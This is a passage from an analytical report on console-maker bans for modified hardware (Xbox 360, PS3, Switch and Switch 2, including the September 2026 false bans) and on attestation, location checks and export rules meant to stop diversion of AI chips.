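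The photos were useful evidence but not proof of innocence. A seller who copies a card and then sells it can no longer photograph it, so a photo helps distinguish the buyer from that seller. But somebody who copies a card, shares the file and keeps the original can take the same photo, as SwitchTools did with a stack of games. The sales listing was more important evidence because it gave an innocent explanation for why copies of the card existed.

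Nintendo could perhaps have avoided this ban by blocking the cards instead of the console, as it reportedly did in some cases on the original Switch. The buyer could then have kept using the console online, though not with those four cards.

Another buyer's console was already banned when he bought it. Dexerto's *Man buys used Switch 2 only to realize Nintendo bricked the console* reports that a shop employee described the Switch 2 as an "open box return". Everything looked new except that somebody had already used the code for *Mario Kart World*. The error code for a permanent ban appeared as soon as he finished the setup.

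Second-hand buyers of Xbox 360s faced the same problem in 2009. Switch 2 owners now advise people to check that a used console can get online before they pay for it. This is easy when the buyer meets the seller, but a buyer can't test a sealed or mail-order console before paying. The check also can't rule out a later ban for something the previous owner did.

### The bans of September 5 to 7, 2026

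On Saturday, September 5, 2026, Switch 2 owners in several countries began to see error code 2124-4508, which Nintendo uses for permanent bans. Many said they had never used pirated games or unauthorised hardware. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* (2026) collected some of the cases:

- OutlandishnessHour37 had bought a new console in June through Tokopedia, an Indonesian online marketplace, and had used only new game cards. The serial number in the settings matched the one on the box.
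- MathPrestigious had bought a console and games from Yodobashi Camera, a well-known Japanese retailer, and owned no used cards. The ban came two days later.
- A Chinese player counted at least 150 people on the social network RedNote who reported losing online features.

Owners tried to work out which of their recent actions had caused the bans. OutlandishnessHour37 had used a one-year subscription code from the retailer that sold the console, and some people suspected that the code came from a fraudulent seller. A British owner who bought only new games blamed connecting to a hotel's Wi-Fi on a trip to France, according to LEVEL UP's *Nintendo Reportedly Bans Multiple Switch 2 Consoles in Error*. Neither theory could explain bans in so many countries within two days.

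By Monday, September 7, many of the consoles were working again, often after a restart. Some owners said support staff had blamed a server fault at Nintendo, though one was told this only on a second call. Edwards (2026), in *Switch 2 Owners Are Getting Banned, and Nintendo Isn’t Saying Why*, traced the explanation to these private conversations and noted that Nintendo had published nothing to confirm it. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* called the evidence more anecdotal than official.

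The pattern still supports the explanation. Consoles in several regions lost and regained access at about the same time, and many of their owners had sent Nintendo no evidence. If Nintendo had reviewed each case separately, it would probably have restored access at different times and asked owners for receipts.

The server fault may not account for every ban that weekend. Beebom (2026) describes a parent whose daughter's console showed a different code, 2181-4008. Telephone support refused to lift the ban, citing "copying cartridges". It may have been an ordinary ban that coincided with the fault, or a mistake that Nintendo had not yet corrected. LEVEL UP reported that consoles with 2181-4008 had also recovered, so the code alone does not show which explanation is right.

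Nintendo had not published an explanation or a count of affected consoles when these reports appeared. Indy100's *Nintendo Switch 2 console bans* said the site had asked Nintendo for clarification. TecnoAndroid's *Nintendo Switch 2 bloccata online* (2026), written after most owners had regained access, also found no public statement. On September 10, Nintendo's American support site still described error code 2124-4508 as a permanent ban.

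Microsoft had been more open than Nintendo about its own false bans. Toulouse admitted the software fault, gave the dates and compensated the owners. Nintendo restored access quickly, but people whose consoles stayed blocked could not tell whether they were still waiting for the fix or had really been banned.

### How a small error rate produces many false bans

Even an accurate system can ban many honest owners, because they far outnumber the owners of modified consoles. The following figures are invented for illustration, not estimates of Nintendo's performance. Suppose that 10 million consoles connect to a service and 1% of them are modified. The maker detects 95% of the modified consoles, wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and bans every console it flags.

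| Consoles | Number | Banned | Not banned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modified | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Unmodified | 9,900,000 | 9,900 | 9,890,100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 104,900 | 9,895,100 |

The 9,900 false bans make up about 9% of all 104,900 bans. Although an honest owner has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being banned, almost 1 in 10 banned owners is honest. People easily confuse these two rates, and a company could truthfully advertise the first while its support staff dealt with the honest owners it had banned.

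The result depends heavily on how common modified consoles are. If only 0.1% of the 10 million were modified, the same system would correctly ban 9,500 and wrongly ban 9,990, so more than half of its bans would be mistaken. This could happen on a new console that few people have learned to modify yet.

Better detection of modified consoles would hardly reduce the share of bans that are mistaken. If the maker caught all 100,000 modified consoles in the first example, 9% of bans would still be false. Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce false bans to 990, or about 1% of the total. A maker could do this by requiring two independent kinds of evidence before a ban, such as a suspicious response from the card and a duplicate certificate, although it would then miss some modified consoles.

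The calculation covers a single round of checks, but a console connects many times. If the maker ran the check every month, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an unmodified console, about 118,000 honest owners would lose access within a year, more than the number of modified consoles. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a console that passes a check will usually pass it again. Still, a maker needs to know its error rate over the life of a console as well as per check.

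### What this means for appeals

In the first example, a support agent who assumed that every banned owner was guilty would be right 91% of the time. That may be why an agent told MathPrestigious that illegal software was to blame, although the owner denied using any. But the people who appeal are not typical of those banned. Suppose that 80% of the honest owners appeal and only 10% of the others do. Honest owners would then send 7,920 appeals and the rest 9,500, so an agent who assumed guilt would be wrong about 45% of the appeals.

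Nintendo hears some appeals, although it offers none on the support page for error 2124-4508. According to community reports cited by International Business Times Australia, support staff pass disputed cases to a fraud review team. In those reports, buyers of used games have often succeeded after proving their purchase, while owners banned over flash cartridges have had less success. The reports come from people who chose to post, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

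A receipt can show where a card came from, but not that the owner never used a flash cartridge. Only the maker has the record of what the console reported. In a case like dmanthey's, the owner can tell Nintendo about the sale, which is the fact it was missing. The owners banned in September 2026 had no such information to give, and Nintendo had to find the mistake in its own system. A sudden rise in bans across many countries, with no new modification to explain it, would be a good reason to suspend the bans and check for a mistake.

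If support refuses, American owners have few practical options. The original Switch agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions, but allows small-claims cases. Owners can opt out of arbitration only by writing to Nintendo within 30 days of buying the console, usually before they have any dispute. The agreement also limits Nintendo's liability to the price of the console. According to BGR, Switch 2 owners must send a formal notice by certified mail before arbitration, and may have to pay Nintendo's legal costs if they don't follow the procedure. Few people would go through this for a $499 machine, and the bar on class actions means that thousands of owners with the same small claim can't share the cost.

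Nintendo has a legitimate reason to keep some of its evidence secret, because a detailed explanation would help makers of flash cartridges avoid detection. It could still have a second employee review the full record, and it could tell the owner whether the ban concerned a game card, a payment or the console itself. The owner could then look for the receipt if the ban concerned a card, or check a subscription code if it concerned a payment.

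Nintendo can also give owners who seem honest the benefit of the doubt at little risk. If it mistakenly reinstates a modified console, it can ban the machine again when the evidence reappears, whereas an honest owner whose appeal fails has to buy another console to get back online. Cartridge makers might abuse this leniency to test new firmware without losing their consoles, but Nintendo could limit that by reinstating each console only once without proof.

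## How well the bans worked

Four results of the bans need separate measures: the share of modified consoles the maker found, the share it kept out afterwards, the number of owners who decided not to modify, and the effect on copying and game sales. A console maker can find most of the modified consoles on its network and still see their owners return on other machines. It can also keep those owners away without reducing the number of people who copy games.

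### The share of modified consoles found

No detection rate is publicly known for Microsoft, Sony or Nintendo. In 2009 Whitten said only that Microsoft does "a really good job understanding what people are doing on the system" (quoted by Alexander). Microsoft knew how many modified consoles it had banned, but to calculate a rate it also needed to know how many had connected. It couldn't count those, because the server can't distinguish a modified console that passes every test from an unmodified one.

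Outsiders can try to estimate the number of modified consoles from downloads of pirated games. TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, used data from public trackers, the servers that help BitTorrent users find one another. It counted 970,000 downloads of the Xbox 360 version of *Modern Warfare 2* by December 27, 2009, according to APH Networks' *Modern Warfare 2 is Most Pirated Game of 2009* (2009). If each download represented one modified console, Microsoft would have caught about 62% of them with 600,000 bans, or about 5% with 50,000, which is in line with the law firm's "tens of thousands".

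Even that wide range is unreliable, because one person may download a game twice or burn copies for three friends, and the count omits people who used private trackers.

Estimates of how many players copy games are often unreliable. ELSPA, a British trade body, believed that nine in ten owners of Nintendo's DS handheld were pirates. According to TechRadar's *Nintendo DS piracy rampant in the US?*, it based this on how easy the R4 flash cartridge was to use. Macrovision, which sold copy protection, surveyed about 6,000 console players in February 2005, but it recruited them from visitors to gaming websites. These players were probably more technically skilled than average, as Jenkins (2005) noted in *New Report Discusses Console Piracy*.

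*How serious is piracy in the videogame industry?* (Fukugawa, 2011) used a broader sample of 9,970 Japanese players, drawn from a million registered survey participants. A survey like this can estimate how many players copy games, if they answer honestly, but not how many of them a console maker's servers would catch.

A console maker could measure its detection rate by modifying some consoles, connecting them to its online service, and counting how many its servers flagged. The result would cover only the modifications the maker already knew about.

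### The share kept out

Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo have not said how many banned owners came back. Microsoft could probably have counted many of them, because players kept their accounts and would have signed in to them again on a different console.

Such a count would have included both owners who returned on an unmodified console and bought games, as the maker wanted, and owners who defeated the ban by returning on the banned console with a copied identity. The trade in Xbox 360 key vaults proves that some owners used copied identities, but not how many.

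Activision reported that nearly two-thirds of the players it temporarily banned for using controller devices came back without them, which is the closest published figure on how well console bans worked. This is weak evidence about modified consoles, because those players only had to unplug a device and wait.

### The owner's choice

Modifying a console pays when the value of the copied games exceeds the chance of a ban multiplied by the value of what the ban removes. If G is the value of the games, p the chance of a ban and L the loss, the condition is:

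G > p × L

Consider two players in 2009 who would each copy two games they would otherwise have bought. MTLR put the average price of a game at about $50, so G is $100 for each player. Suppose a modified console used online has a 75% chance of being banned, a figure invented for this example.

The first player spends every evening on Xbox Live. After a ban he needs another console, which cost about $200 used, so his expected loss is 0.75 × $200, or $150. That is more than the $100 the games are worth to him, so he should not modify his console. The second player never connects, so Microsoft cannot examine his console. His probability of a ban, p, is therefore zero, and he gains the full $100. If he connected once and was banned, he would lose a service he doesn't use, although the console would later sell for less.

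The ban deters the first player less if he can sell the banned console. At the average resale price of $90, his loss falls to $110 and his expected loss to about $83, so he comes out ahead by copying two games, worth $100. Weeks without online play and corrupted saved games would raise the loss again. But someone who would copy ten games, worth $500, comes out ahead even if a ban is certain. The 2009 ban cost an online player about as much as two to four games, and Chen's team later designed the Xbox One so that modifying it would cost more than ten games.

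The timing of a ban also matters. Copied discs don't work in an unmodified replacement console, so a quick ban limits how many copied games the owner can play. The Escapist described the 2009 bans as part of an "annual sweep". A player who copied one game a month could save $600 in the year before a sweep, so delaying bans to hide detection methods also makes modification more profitable.

Replacing a banned Switch 2 cost $499 in 2026, and a banned console cannot download games sold on game-key cards. Even players with no interest in online matches therefore have something to lose, if they connect the console at all.

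The calculation shows which owners had a reason to be deterred, but nobody appears to have surveyed owners to find out which of them were deterred. Microsoft announced its bans six days before *Modern Warfare 2* came out, and many people still downloaded the Xbox 360 version. There might have been more downloads without the bans, and some of the downloaders may have wanted only the single-player story.

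Research on PC games shows another possible deterrent, the loss of friends. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) followed players on Valve's Steam service after Valve marked their profiles with a cheating ban. As a group, they lost nearly twice as many friends as they gained, while other players gained twice as many as they lost. Some of the banned players may have cut these ties themselves. One went from 200 friends to none, and according to the study, he more likely removed them himself than was dropped by all 200. A console ban gives friends less reason to react, because it applies to the machine and the player can use the same profile on another console.

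### Downloads before and after the mass ban

TorrentFreak's yearly lists allow a rough comparison of copying before and after November 2009. *The most pirated video games of 2009* (Williamson, 2009) lists the five most downloaded Xbox 360 games of that year, which total 4.13 million downloads. The top five for 2011, listed by MCV, total 3.89 million. TechRadar's *BitTorrent gaming piracy dropped in 2011* reports a fall of 1.5 million from 2010, so the 2010 total must have been about 5.4 million.

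Downloads of the top Xbox 360 games rose by about 30% in the year after the mass ban. Downloads of the top five PC games rose by 33% over the same period, from 13.6 million to 18.14 million, although Microsoft's console bans did not affect PC players. If the bans had strongly discouraged copying, Xbox 360 downloads should have grown more slowly than PC downloads. *Call of Duty: Black Ops* had 930,000 Xbox 360 downloads in 2010, according to Neowin's *Call of Duty*. It ranked fifth, whereas *Modern Warfare 2* had ranked first a year earlier with 970,000.

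In 2011 the Xbox 360 total fell by 28% and the PC total by only 2%. Microsoft introduced its extra disc checks and new disc format around that time. TechRadar suggested that a lack of big new games might explain part of the decline. That explains the difference between the two platforms less well, because *Modern Warfare 3* and *Battlefield 3* were on both lists. The figures therefore fit an effect of the new disc checks better than an effect of the bans.

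The comparison has several weaknesses. It covers five games a year, each list depends on that year's releases, and the number of Xbox 360 owners was changing too. A ban could also have changed how people used copied games without changing how many they downloaded.

Console games were much less popular with pirates than PC games, a gap Caoili also noted in the 2010 lists. An article in Communications of the ACM credits the move from personal computers to consoles with significantly slowing the damage from piracy. That is evidence for the locks on the consoles at least as much as for the bans. Tom's Hardware's *Crysis 2 Wins Title of Most Pirated Game of 2011* reported that PlayStation 3 downloads were too few that year for TorrentFreak to list. But Sony was also suing hackers and updating its software, so the low number cannot be credited to the bans alone.

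### The effect on sales

No available study measures how a console ban changed game sales, and the industry's estimates of its losses to piracy show how difficult this would be. Nintendo blamed flash cartridges for a fall of nearly 50% in sales of DS games in Europe. According to Sahdev's *Piracy Responsible for 50% DS Software Sales Drop in Europe*, the company monitored ten websites in June 2009, counted 238 million downloads, and put the lost revenue at $10.7 billion. That is $45 per download, roughly the price of a game, which would be accurate only if every download had replaced a sale.

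CESA, a Japanese trade body, made another estimate with a laboratory at Tokyo University. According to Pocket Gamer's *Portable piracy costs the games industry £28 billion, investigation finds*, they used download counts for leading games to calculate that piracy on the DS and Sony's PSP handheld had cost 954 billion yen in Japan between 2004 and 2009. They then multiplied by four to get a worldwide figure, assuming that Japan made up a quarter of the world market. Neither estimate shows how many people would buy a game if they could no longer copy it.

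A study for the European Commission found the opposite, that 100 illegal game downloads led to 24 additional legal transactions, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Big Think's *Does Video Game Piracy Actually Result in More Sales?* misreported this as a 24% increase. Video Games Europe's *European copyright infringements study lacks understanding of industry sales and economics*, the industry's response, objected that the study had applied one method to films, music, books and games despite their different business models.

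*Software piracy and outsourcing in two-sided markets* (Ishihara and Muller, 2020) offers a better way to think about a ban's effect on sales. In its model, a player who buys a game gets its full value minus the price, while a player who pirates it pays nothing but gets only a fraction, γ (gamma), of the value. Ishihara and Muller name the loss of online play as one thing that can lower γ. Players buy the game only if they value it at more than the price divided by 1 − γ.

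Suppose a free copy of a $50 game gives 60% of the value of the original. Only people who value the game at more than $125 will buy it. If a ban removes online play and cuts the copy's value to 40%, that threshold drops to about $83, and everyone who values the game between $83 and $125 switches from copying to buying. If the game has no online mode, the copy keeps its value and sales don't change. A ban should therefore help sales of *Modern Warfare 2* much more than sales of a single-player adventure.

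The model's predictions about bans remain untested. Ishihara and Muller analysed monthly game releases for the DS and PSP in the United States from 2004 to 2012, using Google searches for two hacking devices as a proxy for how easy piracy was. More piracy was associated with a larger share of games from outside companies but had no significant effect on the total number of new games. These results do not support the fear that piracy reduced the choice of games in this market, but the study did not measure sales or the effect of any ban.

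### The four consoles compared

The bans differed in what the maker knew about a console and in how much its owner could lose.

| Console | Identity | Evidence | Loss on being banned | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | Certificate and keys in the key vault | Tests of the drive and disc; further methods secret | Xbox Live; reportedly also game installation and media streaming | Second console or copied key vault |
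| PS3 | Console ID | Unauthorised software or devices; method secret | PlayStation Network and Qriocity | Removing the software after a warning; reportedly a copied ID |
| Switch | Signed device certificate | Invalid tickets and duplicate card certificates | Online play and eShop | Staying offline or using a second console |
| Switch 2 | Unpublished, but specific to the console | Probably flash-cartridge responses and duplicate card IDs | Online play, eShop, game downloads and game-key cards | Second console |

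Nintendo had the best evidence for downloaded games on the original Switch, because signed tickets did not depend on the console sending accurate data. Newer bans take away more of what a buyer paid for, so they deter people more but do more harm when imposed by mistake.

### Protecting online play or fighting piracy

Supporters of the bans can argue that they were meant to protect online play, so continued offline copying does not mean they failed. In a statement reproduced in Kotaku's *Report Xbox Live Bannings Upwards of 1 Million*, Microsoft said it wanted to "combat piracy, and support safer and more secure gameplay".

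Banning cheaters spares other players some unfair defeats, and some evidence suggests it may also stop others from starting to cheat. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) analysed records of about 98 million killings in an online game. Cheaters were responsible for only 0.46% of them, but they killed other players more than four times as often as others killed them. Players who had both watched cheaters and been killed by them took up cheating more often than chance would predict, though the link may not be causal. The study found no such link for players who had only watched cheaters or only been killed by them.

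This supports bans on cheats better than it supports the mass ban of 2009, which targeted consoles with altered disc drives that gave players no advantage in a match. Protecting fair play therefore cannot have been Microsoft's only aim, and it was probably not the main one.

The available figures show that copying continued, but not whether the bans merely moved piracy offline, as critics could argue. The download figures for 2010 fit that argument, as do the Switch owners who kept one console for copied games and another for online play. Confirming it would require knowing how many people played copied games online before the bans and how many played them offline afterwards.

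The original Switch is the strongest case for judging bans only by their effect on online play, because Nintendo could keep copied downloads out of online matches even if people still played them at home. Microsoft wanted Xbox 360 owners to stop copying games, and there is little sign that its largest ban achieved this.

Makers may also gain from piracy. In Ishihara and Muller's model, easy copying makes a console more attractive, and a company that earns licence fees on other firms' games can profit from more piracy when piracy is already common. A company that makes all its own games always loses from more piracy. But the model assumes that every console sale is profitable, and Microsoft sold the first Xbox at a loss, so a pirate who bought only the console cost it money.

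### Lawsuits against sellers

Bans don't affect players who never go online, but lawsuits against the sellers of modification devices can, by making devices such as flash cartridges more expensive or harder to find.

On September 2, 2026, the District Court of The Hague ruled almost entirely in Nintendo's favour against a trader who sold MIG Switch cards and the "dumpers" used to copy game cards. He took orders in Europe and had the goods sent directly from Asia. His site also linked to another site where customers could download more than 400 Switch games, according to Rik (2026) in *Nintendo wint rechtszaak tegen aanbieder piraterij-hardware*.

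The court ordered the trader to hand over his profits and pay at least €22,051.90 in costs, and set penalties of up to €500,000 if he disobeys. Nintendo can seek damages in separate proceedings. The trader must also reveal his business contacts but can withhold individual customers' details, so the ruling does not give Nintendo a list of buyers whose consoles it could investigate.

According to Nintendo's statement in Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Wins Court Case Ruling The Sale Of Switch "Circumvention Devices" Unlawful* (2026), the court followed the reasoning of the EU's highest court and found that the main purpose of these devices was to get round Nintendo's protections. The decision does not automatically ban similar products across the EU. Infobae's *Nintendo gana una batalla legal en Europa* (2026) notes that other courts may consider how a device works and whether it has an independent,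 legitimate use.

In 2010, the same court had prohibited Dutch retailers from selling R4 cartridges for the DS. Sixteen years later, all three websites named in the new case still had "R4" in their addresses. The earlier ruling may have driven some sellers out of business, but it did not end the trade.

American cases have brought larger penalties. Ryan Daly agreed to stop selling MIG devices but carried on, and Nintendo sued him. In September 2025 he accepted a $2 million judgment and a permanent ban on such sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo secures $2 million settlement against Switch modder*. Gary Bowser of Team Xecuter received a 40-month prison sentence and owes Nintendo $14.5 million, according to KultureGeek's *Nintendo fait interdire la vente du MIG Switch en Europe*. According to TweakTown's *MIG Switch seller who took on Nintendo without a lawyer loses case*, Nintendo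 is unlikely to collect the full sum from either man. Nintendo is taking part of Bowser's wages.

In Britain, Nintendo obtained a court order that made internet providers block websites connected with Switch piracy. JURIST's *UK court grants Nintendo injunction* quotes the judge as saying that the public had no legitimate interest in buying devices whose only purpose was circumvention. Schaefer argues in *How Hardware Hacking Constitutes Grey Markets* that Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo exaggerated the harm from modchips and presented them as piracy, although people also used them to run their own software.

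None of these cases showed how many fewer people modified their consoles as a result. A trader who ships directly from China needs little more than a website, so another can easily replace him. The Dutch order to disclose business contacts may therefore matter more than the money, if it leads Nintendo to the suppliers.

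## 2024 to December 2026: attestation and licence checks for AI chips

Like console makers, sellers of AI chips lose control of their hardware after a sale, but they usually worry about chips being moved illegally rather than modified. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. A buyer in a permitted country can acquire the chips legally and then pass them on to a restricted country, which is known as diversion. In 2026 Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a server maker, confirmed that it had shipped the servers containing them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

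A seller's records may not show where its chips have gone. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over alleged smuggling of chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys the export rules, and importing chips into Malaysia does not prove smuggling. If the chips came through another company, though, Nvidia's sales records would not have shown where they went.

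### Four responses to a diverted chip

A seller or a government can respond to diversion in four main ways, which differ in what they take away from the chip's new owner.

| Response | Effect on a diverted chip | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report its location | It keeps running, but the seller or government may learn that it has moved | Nvidia requires a tool for this from some customers, and Congress is considering a wider duty |
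| Refuse support or partner benefits | It keeps running, but its owner may lose repairs, updates or new supplies | Any seller can do this, but Nvidia has announced no such penalty |
| Refuse cloud access without attestation | It can run alone but cannot join a service that demands proof | Recent Nvidia chips can supply some of the proof |
| Require a renewed licence | It stops or slows down when the licence expires | Researchers have published designs, and a congressman plans a bill |

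Much of the discussion goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed building controls into the chips, including remote attestation and operating licences that owners would have to renew. They argued that leading chips already had much of the necessary technology. One of their examples was multiplayer games that use a PC's TPM against cheats, as *Call of Duty* does. But they wanted stronger protection before governments relied on these features against owners with the money and skill to attack a chip physically.

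### Nvidia's attestation service

Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring chips in data centres. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and errors. It also checks the chips' integrity, in a procedure that Nvidia describes in its technical introduction:

1. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration while the chip is running.
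2. The chip signs the measurements with a private key. A device certificate connects this key to Nvidia's root certificate, the one from which all the others derive their authority.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware.
5. The service reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, which shows the result to the operator.

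The check runs once a day or whenever the operator asks for it. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not who owns the chip or which country it is in. A diverted chip with its factory firmware intact would therefore pass.

To catch that chip, Nvidia would also have to check its identity against a list of missing chips, much as Xbox Live checked consoles against a list of banned ones. Nvidia's attestation suite already includes a service for checking the status of certificates, which could serve as the list. In principle, Nvidia could revoke a diverted chip's certificate, and the chip would then fail any check that looked up its status. However, Nvidia presents the suite as a security tool for its customers, not as a means of enforcing export rules.

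A cloud company could use the same procedure to refuse access. Nvidia describes attestation as a gatekeeper for confidential computing, which protects data and programs while a chip is working on them. An AI company could keep its model encrypted and release the key only to chips that pass attestation, so a chip with a revoked certificate could not decrypt the model. This would have little effect on an owner who trains models in a private data centre, because the chips there don't have to pass an outside service's check.

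Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can attest only the two newer generations. For Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200 that many data centres still use, the service can report a temperature or an error but cannot provide a signed proof of integrity.

The Fleet Intelligence agent can read data but cannot change how a chip runs. When Nvidia announced the software as an optional service, it said its chips "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". If a chip stops reporting, Nvidia can therefore see the gap in its records but cannot use Fleet Intelligence to switch the chip off. The gap is also ambiguous, because broken and stolen servers both stop reporting.

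### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip's internet address is poor evidence of its location, because an owner can route the connection through another country. Signal delay is harder to fake. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and measures how long it takes for the chip's signed copy to come back.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and come back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no further away than:

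distance = 100 km × t

Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the landmark. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds over fibre.

A slow reply reveals much less about the chip's location. If the reply takes 45 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres, which includes both Johor and Shanghai. It may have moved, or it may be in the right place on a congested network. The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, and each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. An inspector can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, or add landmarks in other cities to narrow the area.

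An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer while the key stays inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer next to the landmark, so the method depends on keeping the key secure. It also needs landmarks close to the approved data centres, because timing replies from one landmark in Europe could not show whether a chip was in Malaysia or southern China.

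Fleet Intelligence estimates location from signal delay and data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The article is a weak source for a technical claim, and Nvidia's introduction to the service explains the integrity check but does not describe any calculation of location. Nvidia did confirm to Reuters that the software could determine which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this would work against smugglers.

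The doubt is reasonable, because the operator controls the server on which the agent runs and, if dishonest, could falsify anything the chip itself does not sign. An honest operator can still use the agent to prove where its chips are.

### From an optional service to a requirement

Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as optional for customers. The software was generally available by May 13, 2026, when Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its release. On November 30, the week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress about export controls, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out computing power on AI chips.

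According to the announcement, the tool lets these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep sending inspectors to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. Unlike the software, an inspector can find a chip that has never connected to Fleet Intelligence.

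Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 chips and that the number was growing. That total is modest, given Bloomberg's report that Nvidia's disclosures to the government understated its sales to one customer, Megaspeed, by about 50,000 chips. The new requirement should raise the coverage, but it leaves out American companies and foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, and a smuggler could buy through one of those.

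Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that does not comply, or withdraw technical support or partner status. Refusing sales would hurt a company that plans to keep buying chips, but would do little to one that bought them once to resell.

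Honest resellers have a reason to cooperate even without a penalty. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round.

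### The remote-access rules of November 2026

A chip can stay in its approved data centre and pass every integrity check while a company that could not legally buy it rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals too, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule's stated aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

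It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is about the total for 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

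National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to one data centre or to the combined total of several that share computing work. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected providers would therefore seem to stay below the threshold at each, while using twice the permitted amount in total.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so a foreign data centre needs a licence to start providing this much computing power to a Chinese company even if no chips are moved. Companies that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

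Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and keep records of the answers. If the data centre will not say, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead. These checks do not depend on attestation. Attestation can prove which firmware a chip runs, but the name of the company paying to use the chip is in the operator's accounts.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supported a law to give them a firmer legal basis.

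### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a requirement to check where exported chips are. Bill Huizenga (Republican), Bill Foster (Democrat) and six other members introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives on May 15, 2025. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from the law's enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a country such as China.

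The text lists four kinds of mechanism:

- regular inspections or stocktaking at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives the Secretary enough confidence

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are promises made by people, not evidence signed by a chip. An exporter might therefore satisfy the law without any new technology. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, for example by requiring signal checks in Malaysia but accepting company statements in Germany.

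| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | The Secretary reports to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | The Secretary publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | The final rule and the basic requirement are due |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | The Secretary assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | The Secretary may require the stronger mechanisms |

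The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after giving them reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This extra time suits checks based on signal delay, because a slow reply justifies another check but is not yet evidence of smuggling. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

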